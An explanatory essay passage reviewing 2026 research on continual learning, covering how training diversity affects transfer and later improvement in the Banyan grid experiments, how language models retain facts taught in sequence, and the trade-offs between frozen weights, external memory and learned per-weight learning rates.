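Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, made that test in June 2026. They built Banyan, a simulated six-by-six grid in which an agent has to make a particular object by transforming and combining others. The agent can see the whole grid and the object it has to make, but not the recipe. The same two objects always combine in the same way. Tasks vary in three respects:

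| What varies | What it changes | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The walls and the objects' starting positions | The whole recipe |
| Object assignment | Which objects fill the places in a recipe | The order of the steps |
| Topology | How many steps there are and which depend on which | Its knowledge of what objects do |

For the delivery robot, a new layout would be like moving the furniture, a new object assignment like preparing a tray of coffee instead of tea, and a new topology like having to wash the cups before filling them. New topologies are closest to systematic generalisation because the agent has to arrange familiar operations in a new order.

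Seth and colleagues first trained agents on one set of tasks and then on another. To measure how well the earlier learning carried over, they defined the *transfer gap*,

$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}),$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th set of tasks and $S$ is the agent's success rate. An agent that finishes one set at 80% and starts the next at 50% has a gap of −30 points. A gap of zero means that it can start new tasks as well as it finished the old ones.

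They varied one kind of diversity at a time, using from one to 10,000 layouts or object assignments, or from one to 256 topologies. The second set contained only new examples of whatever they were varying. In every case, and with two quite different learning methods, more diversity in the first set brought the gap closer to zero. It also helped the agents predict reward more accurately when they met the second set, which suggests that they had learned a better representation. Agents that had trained on many topologies also did better on the first set after training on the second.

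The results so far favour learning ahead, but the agents had faced only one change. In the next experiment, they trained on ten sets in succession, for 100 million steps each, keeping their weights from one set to the next. At a diversity of $n$, each set contained $n$ layouts and $n$ of the most complex recipes, giving $n^2$ combinations. The agents also practised simpler parts of those recipes.

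At a diversity of 16, the agents kept improving. Their success rate was about 69% at the end of the first set and 94% at the end of the tenth. At 256, the drop at each change nearly disappeared, but so did the improvement, from about 79% at the end of the third set to 81% at the end of the tenth. The final scores fell steadily as diversity rose beyond 16:

| Diversity | Combinations per set | Success at the end of the tenth set |
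|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 94% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 89% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 87% |
| 128 | 16,384 | 83% |
| 256 | 65,536 | 81% |

The most diverse agents' success on the first set rose from 77% when they finished training on it to 93% after the tenth set, although they hadn't practised it in between. Seth and colleagues infer that later training improved the agents' knowledge of what all the sets had in common, at the expense of knowledge specific to the current set.

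Lack of practice is another possible explanation. Every set had the same number of training steps, so an agent had about 390,000 steps per combination at a diversity of 16 but only about 1,500 at 256, enough for six full-length attempts. Longer training on each set might have narrowed the difference. But lack of practice can't fully explain it, because the agents reached 93% on the first set with no more practice per combination than they had on the tenth. If better general knowledge was responsible, it ought to have helped with the tenth set too. Seth and colleagues suspect a "primacy bias", in which the features that a network learns first shape everything it learns later, but they leave this for future work.

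They tried several remedies, none of which restored steady improvement at high diversity:

- Continual backpropagation, the remedy for lost plasticity, didn't prevent the plateau.
- Replay, which added 20% more training on earlier sets, didn't either.
- A separate output layer for each set made success drop to about 10% at every change, because the agent had to learn the new layer first. It also removed the improvement on the first set.
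- A transformer in place of the recurrent network produced the same pattern, as did networks of 16 different sizes.

The pattern also appeared in Kinetix, a simulated two-dimensional physics world where the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one. Success rates were lower throughout, but agents again kept improving at moderate diversity and levelled off at the highest diversity. In a third domain, where the agent moves objects by bumping into them, the researchers tested only one change, increasing the number of object assignments from one to 1,000. This shrank the gap from about −95 points to −50, so agents still had a good deal to relearn.

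Seth and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might work. All three domains are far from real-world conditions, and they didn't test networks with trillions of weights, which might behave differently. Most of the long experiments used only three training runs per condition.

The best level of training diversity depends on how long a system will stay in each new environment. A robot that visits a different building every day would be better off with high diversity, because its performance drops only slightly on arrival, but one that moves once every five years might be better off starting worse and performing better later. Agents at a diversity of 16 were also prepared for new environments, since they had trained on many combinations. The study is therefore no reason to abandon learning ahead, but it does show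 that the preparation that gives the best initial performance doesn't necessarily produce the agent that learns best afterwards.

### Updating a released model

Developers of language models face a similar choice after release. They usually freeze the weights, partly because new training can damage existing abilities. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) explains that a network stores everything it knows in the same set of weights. Training a released model to be better at mathematics, for example, may make it worse at creative writing and programming.

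O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how serious this is for single facts. They taught small language models twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is *cooled* below −10 °C. Training either repeated the same statement in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They tested the models with new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

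After learning all twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. Retention depended on how the model had learned the later facts. In a separate experiment with one original fact and ten later ones, varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original by about 38 percentage points, while varied examples for the original made no clear difference. Forgotten facts also left some trace, since a model trained on repeated statements that failed every question about a fact usually still assigned the statement a higher probability than it had before learning it.

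Variety helped in O'Neill and colleagues' study, but too much of it limited improvement in Banyan. The results are compatible because O'Neill and colleagues varied how they expressed a fact without adding facts, while Seth and colleagues increased the number of things to learn in a fixed time.

For comparison, O'Neill and colleagues gave the original model the relevant fact in its prompt, and it scored 91%. Comparing this with the 46% favours the prompt, because the marking was more lenient and the model didn't have to find the right fact among twenty. Even so, for isolated facts, giving the model a note to read seems to be a much safer form of learning than changing its weights.

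Frozen weights also make a model easier to certify. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its approvals, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to a specific file, so a new file may need all of them again. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing that file. The existing approvals would still match the file, but reviewers tested the model's behaviour before the update, and that behaviour may have changed.

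### Dividing the work

Most serious proposals therefore combine preparation with continued learning, but differ over what belongs to each. The composition model of the hippocampus, for instance, quickly builds a first route from known parts, then corrects it through slower learning. The simplest division for an artificial system is to put general knowledge in the weights, freeze them, and store everything specific to the new environment elsewhere. *Learning on the Job* (2026) takes this approach with language-model agents that learn from feedback after release. The results vary widely by task. On one task, Mistral Large failed all four attempts by itself and succeeded in three with a store of what it had learned. On several others, it failed every time, with or without the store.

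An external memory suits facts like the location of the post room. It also makes mistakes easy to correct, because engineers can delete a wrong note without affecting anything else. But the memory can only help with information the frozen network can already use. Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written reminder that the old sense no longer works would hardly be enough. If the delivery robot received a new arm, or lost the sensor it relied on for balance, its weights would probably have to change.

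The harder design question is how to change the specific knowledge without disturbing the general knowledge. The separate output layers in Banyan were one attempt at this, with shared knowledge in the body of the network and specific knowledge at the end. They failed badly, perhaps because the specific part had to be learned from scratch at each change. A fixed boundary between the two may also be in the wrong place, as happens when designers split a network into the wrong modules.

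Sutton and Javed want the network to find the boundary itself. It would learn a separate learning speed for every weight from experience. Most speeds would become very low, which would protect old knowledge, while a few would stay high enough for the network to learn new things quickly. Continual backpropagation, or something like it, would supply fresh units. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by such methods. Banyan tested only the fresh units, and on a somewhat different problem, so its negative result doesn't refute him. It does mean that fresh units alone aren't sufficient, and he and Javed haven't yet demonstrated the two methods together at the scale they have in mind.

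Javed adds that developers couldn't apply the method to an existing language model, because the network has to acquire its learning speeds during its original training. So even the critics' system would learn much in advance, including which of its weights to change later. The delivery robot would arrive in building fifty-one with its knowledge of corridors nearly fixed and a few weights still free to adjust to a worn wheel.
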